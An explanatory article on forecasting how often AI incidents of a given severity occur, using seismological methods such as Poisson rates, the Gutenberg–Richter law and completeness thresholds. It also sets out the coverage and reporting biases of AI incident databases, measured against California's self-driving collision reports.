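# Forecasting how often AI incidents of a given severity occur

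## Forecasting a rate and predicting an event

Forecasting AI incidents means estimating how many harmful events involving artificial intelligence will occur in a stated period, and how severe they will be. Public databases have collected such events for years. In September 2026, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled three of them and found 9,001 separate incidents since the start of 2016. In one, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and put 24 workers in hospital; in another, a chatbot told a student to die. Some of the people who keep these databases now want to use them for forecasting. Sean McGregor, who heads the organisation behind one of them, the Responsible AI Collaborative, put forecasting on the agenda alongside estimates of past and present harm in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a talk at the US National Institute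 of Standards and Technology. Seismology offers a model. Seismologists cannot say when the next large earthquake will come, but they publish figures that builders and insurers rely on.

A prediction, as seismologists use the word, is a statement that a particular earthquake will occur at a stated time and place and with a stated magnitude. Nobody has ever predicted a major earthquake, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS) in *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*, and the agency does not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future. A forecast is more modest. It gives a probability, or an expected number, of events of a given size in a stated period, with no claim about any single event. For the Los Angeles area, USGS puts the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more within thirty years at 60%, of magnitude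 7 or more at 46%, and of magnitude 7.5 or more at 31%. A reader of those figures does not learn the year, let alone the day. (USGS itself keeps the word "forecast" mostly for the weeks after a large earthquake and calls the long-term figures "probabilities". The model from which the Los Angeles figures come has "Forecast" in its name all the same, and the wider sense is the useful one.)

A forecast of AI incidents would take the same form. A forecaster might expect twelve incidents next year (an illustrative number) in which at least one person dies. The forecaster would be estimating the year's total, without specifying whether the failures will involve robotaxis, chatbots or surgical navigation systems, or whose products they will be. There is no known method for predicting a specific event, such as a certain company's robotaxi killing a pedestrian in Phoenix in the second week of March.

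A vague prediction can look better than it is. According to the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *Earthquake Prediction*, about 17 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more strike somewhere in the world in an average year. If they occur independently, someone who predicts one for next month without naming a place has about a three in four chance of being right. Predicting "a serious deepfake scam this month" shows just as little skill.

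### What goes into a rate

A forecast is built from a catalogue, which lists the time and size of each event. Seismologists measure an earthquake's size by its magnitude, which they compute from instrument readings. No instrument measures the severity of an AI incident, meaning how much harm it did. A death, a wrongly refused pension and a forged nude photograph of a classmate do not obviously belong on one scale.

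Catalogues miss small events, so a careful analyst counts only events above the completeness threshold, the size above which a catalogue contains practically every event. Otherwise, an improvement in the instruments looks like a rise in earthquakes. In *PubTalk 1/2018 — ShakeAlert* (2018), USGS attributes the recent growth of its own catalogue to more seismic instruments, not to more earthquakes. AI incidents enter catalogues through journalists and database editors, whose attention shifts. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) traces one cluster of new records from Kosovo partly to a deliberate search of the local press.

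AI adds a difficulty that seismologists hardly face, because people keep using more of it. Exposure is the amount of use in which incidents could occur, such as miles driven or messages sent. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents mixes exposure with two other quantities. One can write the mixture as a product:

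recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents that reach the record

Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives 10 million miles in one year and 20 million in the next, and recorded injuries rise from 2 to 4. The cars have become no more dangerous, since the rate is still 0.2 injuries per million miles. The count would also have doubled if the mileage had stayed the same and newspapers had started covering every injury instead of half of them. Forecasting next year's count therefore requires forecasting mileage and reporting as well as how dangerous the cars are.

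Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these quantities by putting every question in the same form: among certain subjects with a certain opportunity for harm, how many harmful events occur per period? In their worked example, the question is how many conversations per calendar year there are in which a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and an AI system encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The form is fussy, but forecasters need it to know afterwards which events to count.

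### From a rate to a probability

USGS derives most of its long-term probabilities from the average rate of past events, assuming that the yearly rate is constant. The calculation usually relies on the Poisson process, a model in which events occur independently of one another at a given average rate.

Take events that occur on average 0.2 times a year, or once in five years. Over five years the expected number is 0.2 × 5 = 1. One event is still not certain, because some five-year periods will contain two or three and others none. To find the chance of none, cut the five years into n short slices, each with a chance of 1/n of containing an event. The chance that every slice is empty is (1 − 1/n)^n, and as the slices get shorter this approaches e^(−1), about 0.37. The chance of at least one event is what remains: 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. For any rate λ (events per year) and any period of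 t years,

P(at least one event) = 1 − e^(−λt)

At the same rate of 0.2 a year, the chance is 18% for a single year and 86% for ten.

The formula can also convert a probability into a rate. If large earthquakes near Los Angeles followed a Poisson process, a 60% chance in thirty years would correspond to a rate of about 0.03 a year, or one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more every 33 years. The 31% for magnitude 7.5 would correspond to one every 81 years. The Californian model is more elaborate than a Poisson process, so these rates are calculated from its results and are not its inputs.

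We can also use a Poisson process to estimate how far a count is likely to stray from its average by chance. If fatal incidents average 12 a year, the actual number would fall between 7 and 18 in about nine years out of ten. A jump from 8 one year to 16 the next could well be due to chance.

All of this assumes the rate is known, but it usually isn't. Suppose a catalogue covering five years contains exactly one event. The natural estimate is 0.2 a year, but at the usual 95% confidence level the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.005 to 1.1 a year. The chance of another event in the next five years could then be anywhere from 3% to more than 99%. Forecasters always face this problem with rare, severe events, which is why seismologists use the Gutenberg–Richter law, the regular relation between the numbers of small and large earthquakes, to estimate the rate of large ones from the plentiful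 small ones.

The assumption that events are independent can also fail. Earthquakes set off other earthquakes, and USGS estimates that any given earthquake worldwide has about a 5% chance of being followed by a larger one nearby within a week. AI incidents may also be linked, for instance when one faulty model runs in thousands of products.

### Who would use such forecasts

LibreTexts' *Reducing Our Expectations (Forecasts Rather Than Predictions)* notes that land-use planning, building codes and insurance underwriting depend on earthquake forecasts. Forecasts of AI incidents are likely to have similar users.

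An insurer that covers a company against AI failures needs to estimate how many claims to expect and how much they will cost. At 0.2 claims a year and $10 million a claim, it must charge $2 million a year plus expenses and hold enough in reserve to pay two claims in one year.

A regulator can use a forecast rate to decide how many investigators to hire and, later, to judge whether it has received more reports than it should have expected. Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, within 10 if someone has died, and within 2 for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). The Act gives authorities little help in judging whether the number of reports is unexpectedly high. Mengesha and colleagues observe that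 it requires some providers to collect and analyse data on their systems after release but doesn't specify a method of analysis. In their interviews, people who work on AI risk in government institutes, industry, universities and civil society consistently wanted to know which harms are becoming more frequent or more severe.

Emergency planners care more about bad months than about the average. California's law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Such an office has to plan for several emergencies at once. Even if fatal incidents follow a Poisson process, occurring independently at an average rate of one a month, there is a nearly two in three chance that at least one calendar month in a year will have three or more. A cluster of incidents therefore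 doesn't necessarily mean that the rate is rising. If incidents trigger one another, the bad months will be worse.

### The databases

Four public sources supply much of the data for research on AI incidents. The oldest of their definitions of an incident is also the broadest.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on editors and on submissions from the public. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part, and they do not judge whether every allegation is true. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as a near harm. A report is one article or other document about an incident. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives 5,499 reports for 1,366 incidents in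 March 2026, or about four per incident. By late September 2026, the incident numbers had reached 1,697.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM), which finds its entries automatically through a news service. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM held about 18,935 entries around 10 November 2026, but these include hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm but have not yet done so. One example is a warning by the head of Germany's employment agency that the country may lose 800,000 jobs to AI over fifteen years. After Allmendinger and colleagues removed the hazards and merged duplicates, AIM contributed 6,129 incidents to their total.

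The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and is now an open, independent collection, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. It covers controversies as well as incidents, and includes algorithms that few people would call AI. Allmendinger and colleagues found 2,872 distinct incidents in AIID and AIAAIC combined in September 2026. Since AIID had fewer than 1,700 at the time, AIAAIC must contain more than a thousand that AIID lacks.

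The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* takes all its incidents from AIID and uses a language model to sort them by risk, cause and harm and to rate the severity of each. This makes it the closest thing to what a seismologist would call a catalogue. According to its undated front page, the tracker covers 1,600 incidents; AIID's own numbering passed that figure in the summer of 2026.

### Four conditions

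An earthquake catalogue can be used to make forecasts because it meets certain conditions, at least roughly. An AI incident database would have to meet the same conditions.

1. The record must be sufficiently complete, at least above some known severity. A large collection is not enough. NASA gathers voluntary reports of aviation incidents, and holds that they cannot yield an estimate of total frequency or a stable trend, as Kumar, HN and colleagues recall in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026). They accept the same limit for their own catalogue of 487 events involving AI agents, systems that act through software tools.
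2. There must be a usable severity scale. Two people who rate the same incident should arrive at about the same level, and a given level should mean the same amount of harm this year as it did five years ago.
3. The rate must be stable, or else someone must be able to model how it changes. For AI that means a model of exposure, and perhaps of bursts of incidents after the release of a major new system.
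4. The forecast must face a test against later events. The forecaster fixes the numbers first, waits, and then compares them with what happened, which seismologists call a prospective test. A model that merely fits the past has not yet shown that it can forecast.

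## How earthquake counts yield the rate of large earthquakes

Gutenberg and Richter (1944), in *Frequency of earthquakes in California*, observed that estimates of how often destructive shocks strike the state had usually rested on a very imperfect historical record. They set out to revise those estimates by comparing Californian earthquakes with those of the whole world. The law that carries their names relates the number of earthquakes to their magnitude:

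log10 N(M) = a − bM

Here N(M) is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more in a given region and period. The constant a measures how active the region is, and b, the b-value, measures how quickly the numbers fall as magnitude rises. Adding 1 to M divides N by 10^b. At b = 1, a region with 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more should have about 100 of magnitude 4 or more and 10 of magnitude 5 or more. The long-term global b-value is around 1, according to *SeismoStats* (Mirwald, Schmid and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software package for such calculations.

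Magnitude is a logarithmic scale. Richter (1935), in *An Instrumental Earthquake Magnitude Scale*, introduced it to rate shocks by their original energy, whatever their effects at any particular place. Seismologists now tie it to the seismic moment, which is the area of fault that slipped times the average slip times the stiffness of the rock. Corral and Serra (2019), in *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution*, give the conversion as M = 2(log10 x − 9.1)/3, where x is the moment in newton-metres. One unit of magnitude thus multiplies the moment by 10^1.5, or about 32. The released energy grows in roughly the same proportion, although Gutenberg and Richter (1956) allowed that large and complex earthquakes may not have an exact one-to-one relation between magnitude and energy. Putting the conversion into the law gives

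N(x) = C × x^(−2b/3)

where C is a constant. This is a power law. At b = 1, earthquakes that release ten times as much energy are only 4.6 times rarer, and the same factor applies again at the next tenfold step. Magnitudes decline exponentially, but the energies behind them have a heavy tail: very large releases are much more common than an exponential decline in energy would allow.

### Estimating b from an average

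Sandri and Marzocchi (2007), in *A technical note on the bias in the estimation of the b-value*, conclude that nobody should use least squares, the standard method of fitting a line, to estimate b from the slope of a plot of log10 N against M. Each point on the plot also counts all the events in the points to its right, so one unusual earthquake shifts many points at once. Taking logarithms adds further distortion.

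The usual estimate comes from Aki (1965), in *Maximum likelihood estimate of b in the formula log N=a-bM*, and needs only the average magnitude. Call the completeness threshold Mc, and let y be the amount by which an earthquake exceeds it. Under the law, the share of events with an excess of at least y is 10^(−by), which is an exponential distribution with decay rate β = b ln 10. For n independent events, the probability density of the whole sample is β^n e^(−βS), where S is the sum of the excesses. Aki's estimate is the β that makes this density as large as possible. Its logarithm is n ln β − βS, which peaks where n/β = S, so β is 1 divided by the average excess. In terms of b,

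b = log10(e) / (mean magnitude − Mc) ≈ 0.434 / (mean magnitude − Mc)

If earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more have an average magnitude of 3.43, b is 1. If their average is 3.54, b is 0.8, because a larger share of them are big.

The standard error is about b/√n. When b = 1, it is 0.03 for 1,000 events and 0.14 for 50. Utsu, in *A Method for Determining the Value of b in a Formula* (1965), independently derived the same estimate and tested it on 400 artificial sets of 50 magnitudes drawn from tables of random numbers. His estimates of b had a spread of 0.13, compared with 0.18 for least squares.

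Rounding needs a correction. Most catalogues give magnitudes to one decimal place, so an earthquake listed as 3.0 may really have been a 2.95, and the list begins at 2.95 instead of 3.0. Utsu's remedy is to lower Mc by half the width of a rounding step. There is also an exact formula, in which w is the width of a step:

b = ln(1 + w / (mean magnitude − Mc)) / (w ln 10)

Tinti and Gasperini (2024), in *The estimation of b-value of the frequency–magnitude distribution*, tested all three versions on 10,000 simulated catalogues of 1,000 events each, with a true b of 1. When magnitudes were rounded to steps of 0.1, the average estimate was 1.126 with Aki's uncorrected formula, 0.997 with Utsu's and 1.001 with the exact one. With steps of 0.5, as coarser scales require, the uncorrected formula gave 1.88 and Utsu's gave 0.90, while the exact one still gave 1.001.

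### From magnitude 3 to magnitude 7

If a region has had 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more in ten years, the expected number of magnitude 7 or more in another ten years is 1,000 × 10^(−4b).

| b | Expected number in ten years | Average interval | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 16 years | 47% |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 100 years | 10% |
| 1.2 | 0.016 | 630 years | 1.6% |

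Changing b by 0.2 changes the expected number of magnitude 7 earthquakes about sixfold, because the slope applies to each of the four units of magnitude between 3 and 7. At magnitude 4, only one unit away, the same change would alter the expected number by a factor of about 1.6, from 100 to 158 if b were lower or to 63 if it were higher.

With 1,000 events and an estimate of b = 1, the 95% range for b is 0.94 to 1.06. The expected number of large earthquakes is then between 0.056 and 0.18 per decade. The upper figure is about three times the lower, which is precise enough for builders and insurers to use.

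If the instruments had recorded 50 earthquakes in only six months, the rate would still be 100 a year. With b again estimated at 1, the best estimate would still be 0.1 large earthquakes a decade. But the range for b would widen to between 0.72 and 1.28, so the expected number per decade could be anywhere from 0.008 to 1.3. That is a range from one magnitude 7 earthquake about every 1,300 years to one about every 8 years. The highest rate is about 165 times the lowest, even before allowing for chance in the count of 50.

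Samples of this size are common. *The 2016 Mw 7.0 Kumamoto Earthquake Sequence, Japan revisited* (2026) maps b around a Japanese earthquake from as few as 50 events at each point. Marzocchi, Spassiani and colleagues (2019), in *How to be fooled searching for significant variations of the b-value*, show how such maps can mislead. They simulated about 3.7 million earthquakes over 10,000 years, with b equal to 1 throughout. They then estimated b from the events in the year before each large shock, as a researcher looking for warning signs might. The estimate was significantly below 1 in 23% of cases, rather than the 5% expected by chance. One strong foreshock is enough to raise the average magnitude and so lower the estimate of b. The researchers advise using at least a thousand events.

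A forecaster with only 50 earthquakes can instead borrow the slope, b, from elsewhere. Seismologists disagree on whether b really varies from place to place. Some hold that it is essentially constant and close to 1, while others find variations and read them as signs of stress in the rock. Utsu recalculated many published values, sometimes reversing the original conclusion, and found rather few convincing cases of variation. Marzocchi and colleagues note that the best-performing forecasting models commonly keep b constant. So the forecaster can take the count from the region and the slope from a much larger area. This is possible only because seismologists have already measured the slope in many other places.

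### Finding the completeness threshold

To estimate b, the analyst first has to find Mc. Mirwald and colleagues describe three common methods. The simplest takes the magnitude with the most recorded events and adds 0.2. Smaller earthquakes are more common, so if the recorded numbers fall below a certain magnitude, the instruments must be missing some. Another method raises Mc step by step until the estimate of b stops rising. The third uses the lowest Mc above which the magnitudes pass a statistical test for an exponential distribution. On the Swiss catalogue for 2024, the three methods gave Mc values of 1.1, 1.5 and 1.6.

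A threshold that is too low makes the estimate of b too small. The missing earthquakes are mostly small, so the average magnitude of the rest is too high, and large earthquakes look more frequent than they are. Tinti and Gasperini measured this effect on simulated catalogues with a true b of 1, from which they had removed most of the small events. With the threshold at 0.4, where instruments would have missed nearly everything, the exact formula gave a b of 0.44. It gave 0.92 at 1.1, the most common magnitude in the catalogue, and 0.99 at 1.3. Even the bias at 1.1 would double the forecast number of large earthquakes when extrapolated over four units of magnitude.

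Greater caution leaves fewer events to analyse. In the same simulations, the move from 0.4 to 1.3 cut the average sample from 1,093 events to 541. *The Effect of Declustering on the Size Distribution of Mainshocks* (Mizrahi, Nandan and Wiemer, 2020) used a threshold of 3.6 to be safe, although its catalogue passed the test for an exponential distribution at 3.0. At b = 1, the higher threshold discards three quarters of the events above 3.0.

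Even a catalogue that passes the test can be incomplete enough to distort b. Marzocchi and colleagues simulated catalogues of 2,000 events in which the instruments missed 7% of earthquakes right at the threshold. The test did not detect the missing events, yet the estimates of b differed significantly from the true value three times as often as they should have. In another simulation they split 1,000 events into five groups and made only one group incomplete. The whole catalogue usually looked complete, but b was significantly too low in the incomplete group about 70% of the time. An analyst who checks a catalogue only as a whole and then compares its parts may therefore find a difference in b caused entirely by incomplete recording.

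Luqi and Atkinson (2015) explain in *Spatiotemporal variations in the completeness magnitude of the Composite Alberta Seismicity Catalog* that most methods that work from the catalogue take the threshold to be the point where the counts depart from the Gutenberg–Richter law. These methods are also somewhat circular, because they presuppose the law. Schorlemmer and Woessner (2008), in *Probability of Detecting an Earthquake*, avoid this by using each station's record of which earthquakes it detected and which it missed to calculate the chance that the network detects an earthquake of a given size at a given place. They found that the catalogue for most of southern California was complete down to smaller magnitudes than the traditional methods had indicated, though in some places those methods had put the threshold too low.

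### Why small aftershocks go missing

The threshold also changes with time, most sharply after a large earthquake. The ground keeps shaking and the records of many aftershocks overlap, so larger aftershocks hide the small ones. Kagan writes in *Statistical Distributions of Earthquake Numbers* (2009) that small aftershocks are usually missing from catalogues for a few hours to a few days after a strong earthquake. Adding stations helps only to a degree, because the overlap of the records matters more than the coverage of the area, according to work cited in *Embracing Data Incompleteness for Better Earthquake Forecasting* (2021).

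Prabowo and Petrillo (2026), in *Is Earthquake Replenishment Sufficient for Unbiased b-Value Estimation?*, simulate the loss with a simple rule. After an earthquake of magnitude m, the network detects only events of at least

m + 0.9 − 1.4 log10(t)

where t is the time since that earthquake in seconds. After a magnitude 7.2, the rule puts the threshold at about 5.6 after one minute, 3.1 after an hour and 1.2 after a day. Every aftershock also raises the threshold in its turn. In one simulated sequence of 18,144 earthquakes the rule removed 9,197. Across 500 sequences with a true b of 1, the standard estimate came out 12% too low with a cut at magnitude 1 and still almost 10% too low with a cut at magnitude 2. In the example of the 1,000 earthquakes, an error of 12% would make magnitude 7 events look three times as frequent as they are.

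One remedy uses differences between magnitudes. If the network has just detected an earthquake of magnitude 3, it would very probably also detect a later one of magnitude 3.5, even when noise is high. The analyst therefore takes the difference between each earthquake's magnitude and that of the next one in the catalogue that is larger. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, these differences follow the same exponential decline as the magnitudes themselves, so the analyst can calculate b from their average. Two estimators of this kind came within 1% of the true value on average, without restoring the missing events.

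Another remedy is to estimate how many events are missing and add artificial ones. For the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquake in California, Prabowo and Petrillo added 18,113 events to the 14,308 in the catalogue. In the simulations, adding events reduced the error of the standard estimate to between 1% and 2%. The added events also give a fuller picture of how the number of aftershocks declined, which a slope alone cannot provide.

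### The largest possible earthquake

The law cannot hold for earthquakes of every size. At b = 1, an increase of one unit in magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer, but each releases about 32 times as much energy. Earthquakes between magnitude 7 and 8 therefore release about three times as much energy in total as those between 6 and 7, and the total roughly triples again with each further unit. Without an upper limit, the average earthquake would have infinite energy. Faults have finite length and the Earth has finite energy, so above some magnitude the number of earthquakes must fall faster than the law predicts.

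Seismologists have several formulas for how earthquake counts fall off at the largest magnitudes. The simplest cuts the distribution off at a maximum magnitude. Others use a smooth transition around a "corner magnitude", above which the counts fall much faster. Corral and Serra fitted such formulas to the 7,585 earthquakes above magnitude 5.75 that a global catalogue recorded between 1977 and mid-2012. With one of the smooth versions, the data were consistent with a corner magnitude anywhere from 8.6 to 10.2. An earthquake at the top of that range has about 250 times the seismic moment of one at the bottom.

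A short catalogue with no large earthquakes is weak evidence that they are impossible. At b = 1, the region with 1,000 small earthquakes should have had about one earthquake of magnitude 6 or more in its ten years. If the law continues upwards without limit, the chance of a decade with no magnitude 7 is 90%. If magnitude 7 is impossible there, the chance is 100%, so a decade without one fits both cases about equally well. It would take about 300 years without a magnitude 7 to make the unlimited law implausible at the usual 5% level, and even that catalogue would be too short to test the law at magnitude 8.

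Researchers disagree about how many years of global records they need to estimate the upper limit on earthquake magnitude. Zöller estimated that for one formula they might need 200,000 years. Corral and Serra object that his calculation keeps the largest observed earthquake fixed as the catalogue grows, though a longer catalogue would probably contain a larger one. They estimate that if there were a sharp cut-off at magnitude 9.5, seismologists could use the global catalogue to place it between about 9.1 and 9.5 by 2042, and between 9.3 and 9.5 around 2147. These waits are far shorter than 200,000 years, but still too long for anyone building a dam now.

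Practitioners still have to choose a limit. Weichert (1980) held that a realistic analysis must allow for a regional maximum even where nobody can yet estimate it reliably. *Distribution of Maximum Earthquake Magnitudes in Future Time Intervals* (2009) replaces the unstable maximum with a more manageable quantity, the largest earthquake that will occur in a stated future period. Forecasting this quantity doesn't require a claim about what could happen in ten thousand years. In the example region, the largest earthquake of the next ten years has a 50% chance of exceeding magnitude 6.2 and a 5% chance of exceeding 7.3, if the law holds up to those magnitudes.

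### Characteristic earthquakes

The extrapolation described so far applies to whole regions, and seismologists dispute whether it works on single faults. *Asymptotic Behavior of a Model of Characteristic Earthquakes* describes the Gutenberg–Richter law as a property of regional seismicity that appears when one averages over a large enough area and a long enough time. On this account, many individual faults follow a power law only for small earthquakes. These faults also produce large "characteristic earthquakes", which break most of the fault's length, are similar in size and recur at fairly regular intervals.

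If this is right, the number of small earthquakes on such a fault is a poor guide to the number of large ones. Suppose (the figures are invented) that extrapolating from a fault's small earthquakes gives one magnitude 7 every 1,000 years, but trenches dug across the fault show one every 200. The extrapolation would then predict only a fifth of the true number. It underestimates the danger in this case, whereas it overestimates the danger when the distribution bends downward at the largest magnitudes.

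*Gutenberg Richter and Characteristic Earthquake Behavior in Simple Mean-Field Models* gives a physical argument for the idea, using a simplified fault whose friction weakens as it slips. If the model fault is smaller than a critical area, its earthquakes follow only the power law. On a larger fault, a slip that grows beyond the critical size continues until the whole fault has broken, so the fault produces small events and complete ruptures, with nothing in between. The size of a complete rupture depends on the size of the fault, so a region with many faults of different lengths can still show a straight line overall.

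The evidence for this hypothesis is harder to judge. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, is sympathetic to it but calls it controversial and discusses what would follow "if proven valid". His example is a thin strip around the San Andreas fault in California, where the large earthquakes lie visibly above the line that fits the smaller ones. This result depends heavily on how one draws the strip. A narrow strip leaves out small earthquakes on neighbouring faults but keeps the large ruptures, because those ruptures are what marked out the fault. A few decades of instrumental records will also contain one or two such ruptures at most, and observing one where 0.2 were expected is weak evidence of a real excess. Where the records reach further back, the old earthquakes come from trenches or chronicles and the small ones from instruments, so the data for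 large and small earthquakes have different thresholds and different errors.

### Using the method on other data

Aki's formula contains nothing specific to earthquakes, and analysts have fitted similar laws to other kinds of harm. But fitting such a law to observed events does not by itself justify extrapolating to more severe ones.

Each step of one magnitude unit multiplies an earthquake's seismic moment by 32, whether from 3 to 4 or from 7 to 8. If a committee instead sorted AI incidents into levels 1 to 5 by judgement, it could obtain a b-value of 1 by drawing the boundaries so that the number of incidents at or above each level was a tenth of the number at or above the level below. The straight line would then result from the choice of boundaries, and extending it to level 6 would yield a number with no clear meaning. Measuring severity in deaths or dollars avoids this problem but leaves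 out harms that nobody measures in either. A scale with few levels also rounds severity heavily, so the analyst would need the exact formula for b.

The completeness threshold has to lie on the same scale, and the analyst needs to know how it changes over time. Methods that assume the Gutenberg–Richter law are of little use for a new kind of data, because it is not yet known whether the law holds there. A database may contain few minor incidents because they are rare or because journalists ignored them. To distinguish these explanations using Schorlemmer and Woessner's approach, the analyst would have to measure the probability that a harm of a given size enters the database.

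Finally, the same process has to produce both small and large events. Mirwald and colleagues warn that some earthquake catalogues contain quarry blasts, which distort both a and b. Because blasts are small, they tend to steepen the slope and make large earthquakes look rarer than they are. Similarly, a catalogue of AI incidents could mix thousands of embarrassing chatbot answers with a handful of robotaxi collisions. The chatbot answers would raise b and lower the forecast of road deaths, though they have no bearing on how robotaxis drive. Separate catalogues for each kind of failure would avoid this, but each would contain fewer events. With 50 events and a b-value of 1, the forecast for events four units up the scale is uncertain by a factor of more than ten in either direction.

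## What AI incident databases record and what they miss

An AI incident enters the AI Incident Database (AIID) only after someone notices the harm and connects it with AI, someone publishes an account, someone submits that account, and an editor accepts it as a new incident. Earthquake catalogues depend less on human attention, because instruments record the shaking whether or not anyone takes an interest. The share of AI incidents that reach the database is the product of the chances of passing each step. To use invented figures, if people notice half of all incidents of some kind, journalists write about a fifth of those, volunteers submit half of the published cases, and editors accept 90% of the submissions, the database holds 4.5% of the incidents that occurred.

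### From the harm to the entry

Companies that run AI systems monitor them automatically, but the monitors miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in cloud services for generative AI, in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents, even though these were technical faults that staff wanted to find. A job applicant whom a screening program wrongly rejects usually cannot tell that software made the decision, let alone that it made a mistake, because the letter is the same one everyone else gets. When a harm is spread thinly over many people, each may have little reason to complain. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the companies themselves may be unable to detect such harms, in which case detection depends entirely on the people affected.

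Publicity also affects which incidents are recorded. AIID draws on the media, so it has no systematic record of internal failures, failures that attracted little coverage, or failures that a company resolved quietly (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026, *The AI incident disclosure shadow*). The AIAAC Repository's definition of an incident requires that an event "becomes public". Coverage can also lead to more coverage. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, describe an AIID blog post that called deepfake-enabled fraud "now a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a headline about a "study" that had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Headlines like that can prompt other reporters to look for cases, which are then added to the database.

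Someone must then submit the published account. AIID ranks its contributors on a leaderboard to encourage submissions, which helps the collection grow but makes its counts harder to use as statistics. One active volunteer interested in robotaxis can change the mix of recorded incidents, just as the search of the Kosovo press did.

Finally, an editor decides whether an article describes a new incident or adds a report to an old one. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems. They ask when an incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure counts once or many times, and how to count the harm when one model affects many people. Suppose a benefits program wrongly cuts payments to 10,000 families. The database gains one incident if a national newspaper exposes the program, but it may gain five if local papers each find a different family and nobody sees the connection.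 A forecast of the number of incidents is therefore a poor guide to how many people will be harmed, unless each entry also records how many people it affected.

### Near misses

The definitions differ most over events in which nobody was harmed. AIID includes near harms, and AIAAIC includes events that could cause harm. The OECD's definition of an incident and the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident both require harm to have occurred. If a robotaxi runs a red light and a cyclist swerves out of its way, AIID can record the event as an incident, but it doesn't meet the EU's definition.

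Near misses could be as useful to forecasters as small earthquakes are to seismologists, but they are the events least likely to become news. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. A database that accepts near misses but captures only a few cannot show how much more common they are than injuries.

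### Delay

Some incidents are reported late. For the self-driving incidents in AIID, Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days between the event and the report. They fitted a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) to the delays, and its median is about 17 days. The mean is much higher because most incidents are reported within weeks but a few take years. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day.

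An analyst can correct for reporting delay, as epidemiologists do when they estimate current infections from incomplete reports. On the fitted curve, about 59% of the incidents that eventually surface do so within 30 days, so if AIID lists six incidents from a month ago, the eventual number should be around ten. Abraham and colleagues applied this kind of correction to the last six months of their data. It accounts for incidents that are reported late, but not for those that are never reported.

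The trend in incident counts can reverse depending on which date is used. When Abraham and colleagues dated self-driving incidents by when they occurred, the expected number rose by 44% roughly every 37 months, but it fell when they used the report date.

### A comparison with California's collision reports

Measuring how much a database misses requires a second record that does not depend on the press. California has such a record for self-driving cars because companies that test them on public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues treat these reports as the most accurate record available and compare AIID with them.

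The AIID sample contains 75 self-driving incidents, with 565 reports, between July 2014 and February 2025. It has no incidents for 73 of those 128 months. The California DMV file contains 793 collision reports. Even if all 75 incidents were collisions in California, AIID would contain fewer than one in ten of the collisions reported to the DMV. Some of the 75 were not collisions, including one about the navigation app Waze during a wildfire and one about claims that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

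The number of incidents in AIID barely rose and fell with the number of collisions, which makes its low coverage a bigger problem. In the period both records cover, AIID had between 0 and 4 incidents a month and the DMV had between 0 and 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series against the other by up to six months, in case press reports lagged behind the collisions. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a shift of two months, and no shift gave a statistically significant result.

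The correlation is weak partly because the numbers are small. If each collision had the same 6% chance of entering AIID, and collisions averaged ten a month with a standard deviation of 4 or 5, it would be a matter of luck whether a given month had no entries or two. The expected correlation would then be only 0.3 to 0.4. The observed correlation is lower still, but 0.4 is a fairer benchmark for it than 1.

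Abraham and colleagues then asked whether the two records would lead an analyst to the same view of the risk. Borrowing from epidemiology, they define six phases in the life of a type of incident, among them "no evidenced occurrence", "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". A rule assigns each month to a phase according to how its count compares with the average and whether the counts are rising. Applied separately to AIID and the DMV file, the rule gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, where chance alone would have given 9.7%. The usual measure of agreement beyond chance, Cohen's kappa, is

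κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and a kappa of 0 means no more than chance.

This comparison somewhat understates how informative AIID is. AIID had no incident in 46 of the months, so the rule assigned them "no evidenced occurrence", a phase it never assigned to the DMV data, and agreement was impossible. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, or 33%, against roughly 21% by chance. AIID therefore held a little information about the phase, but far too little for a regulator to act on. The rule is also fragile, because a small change in one of its thresholds moves 26 months of the AIID series to a different phase.

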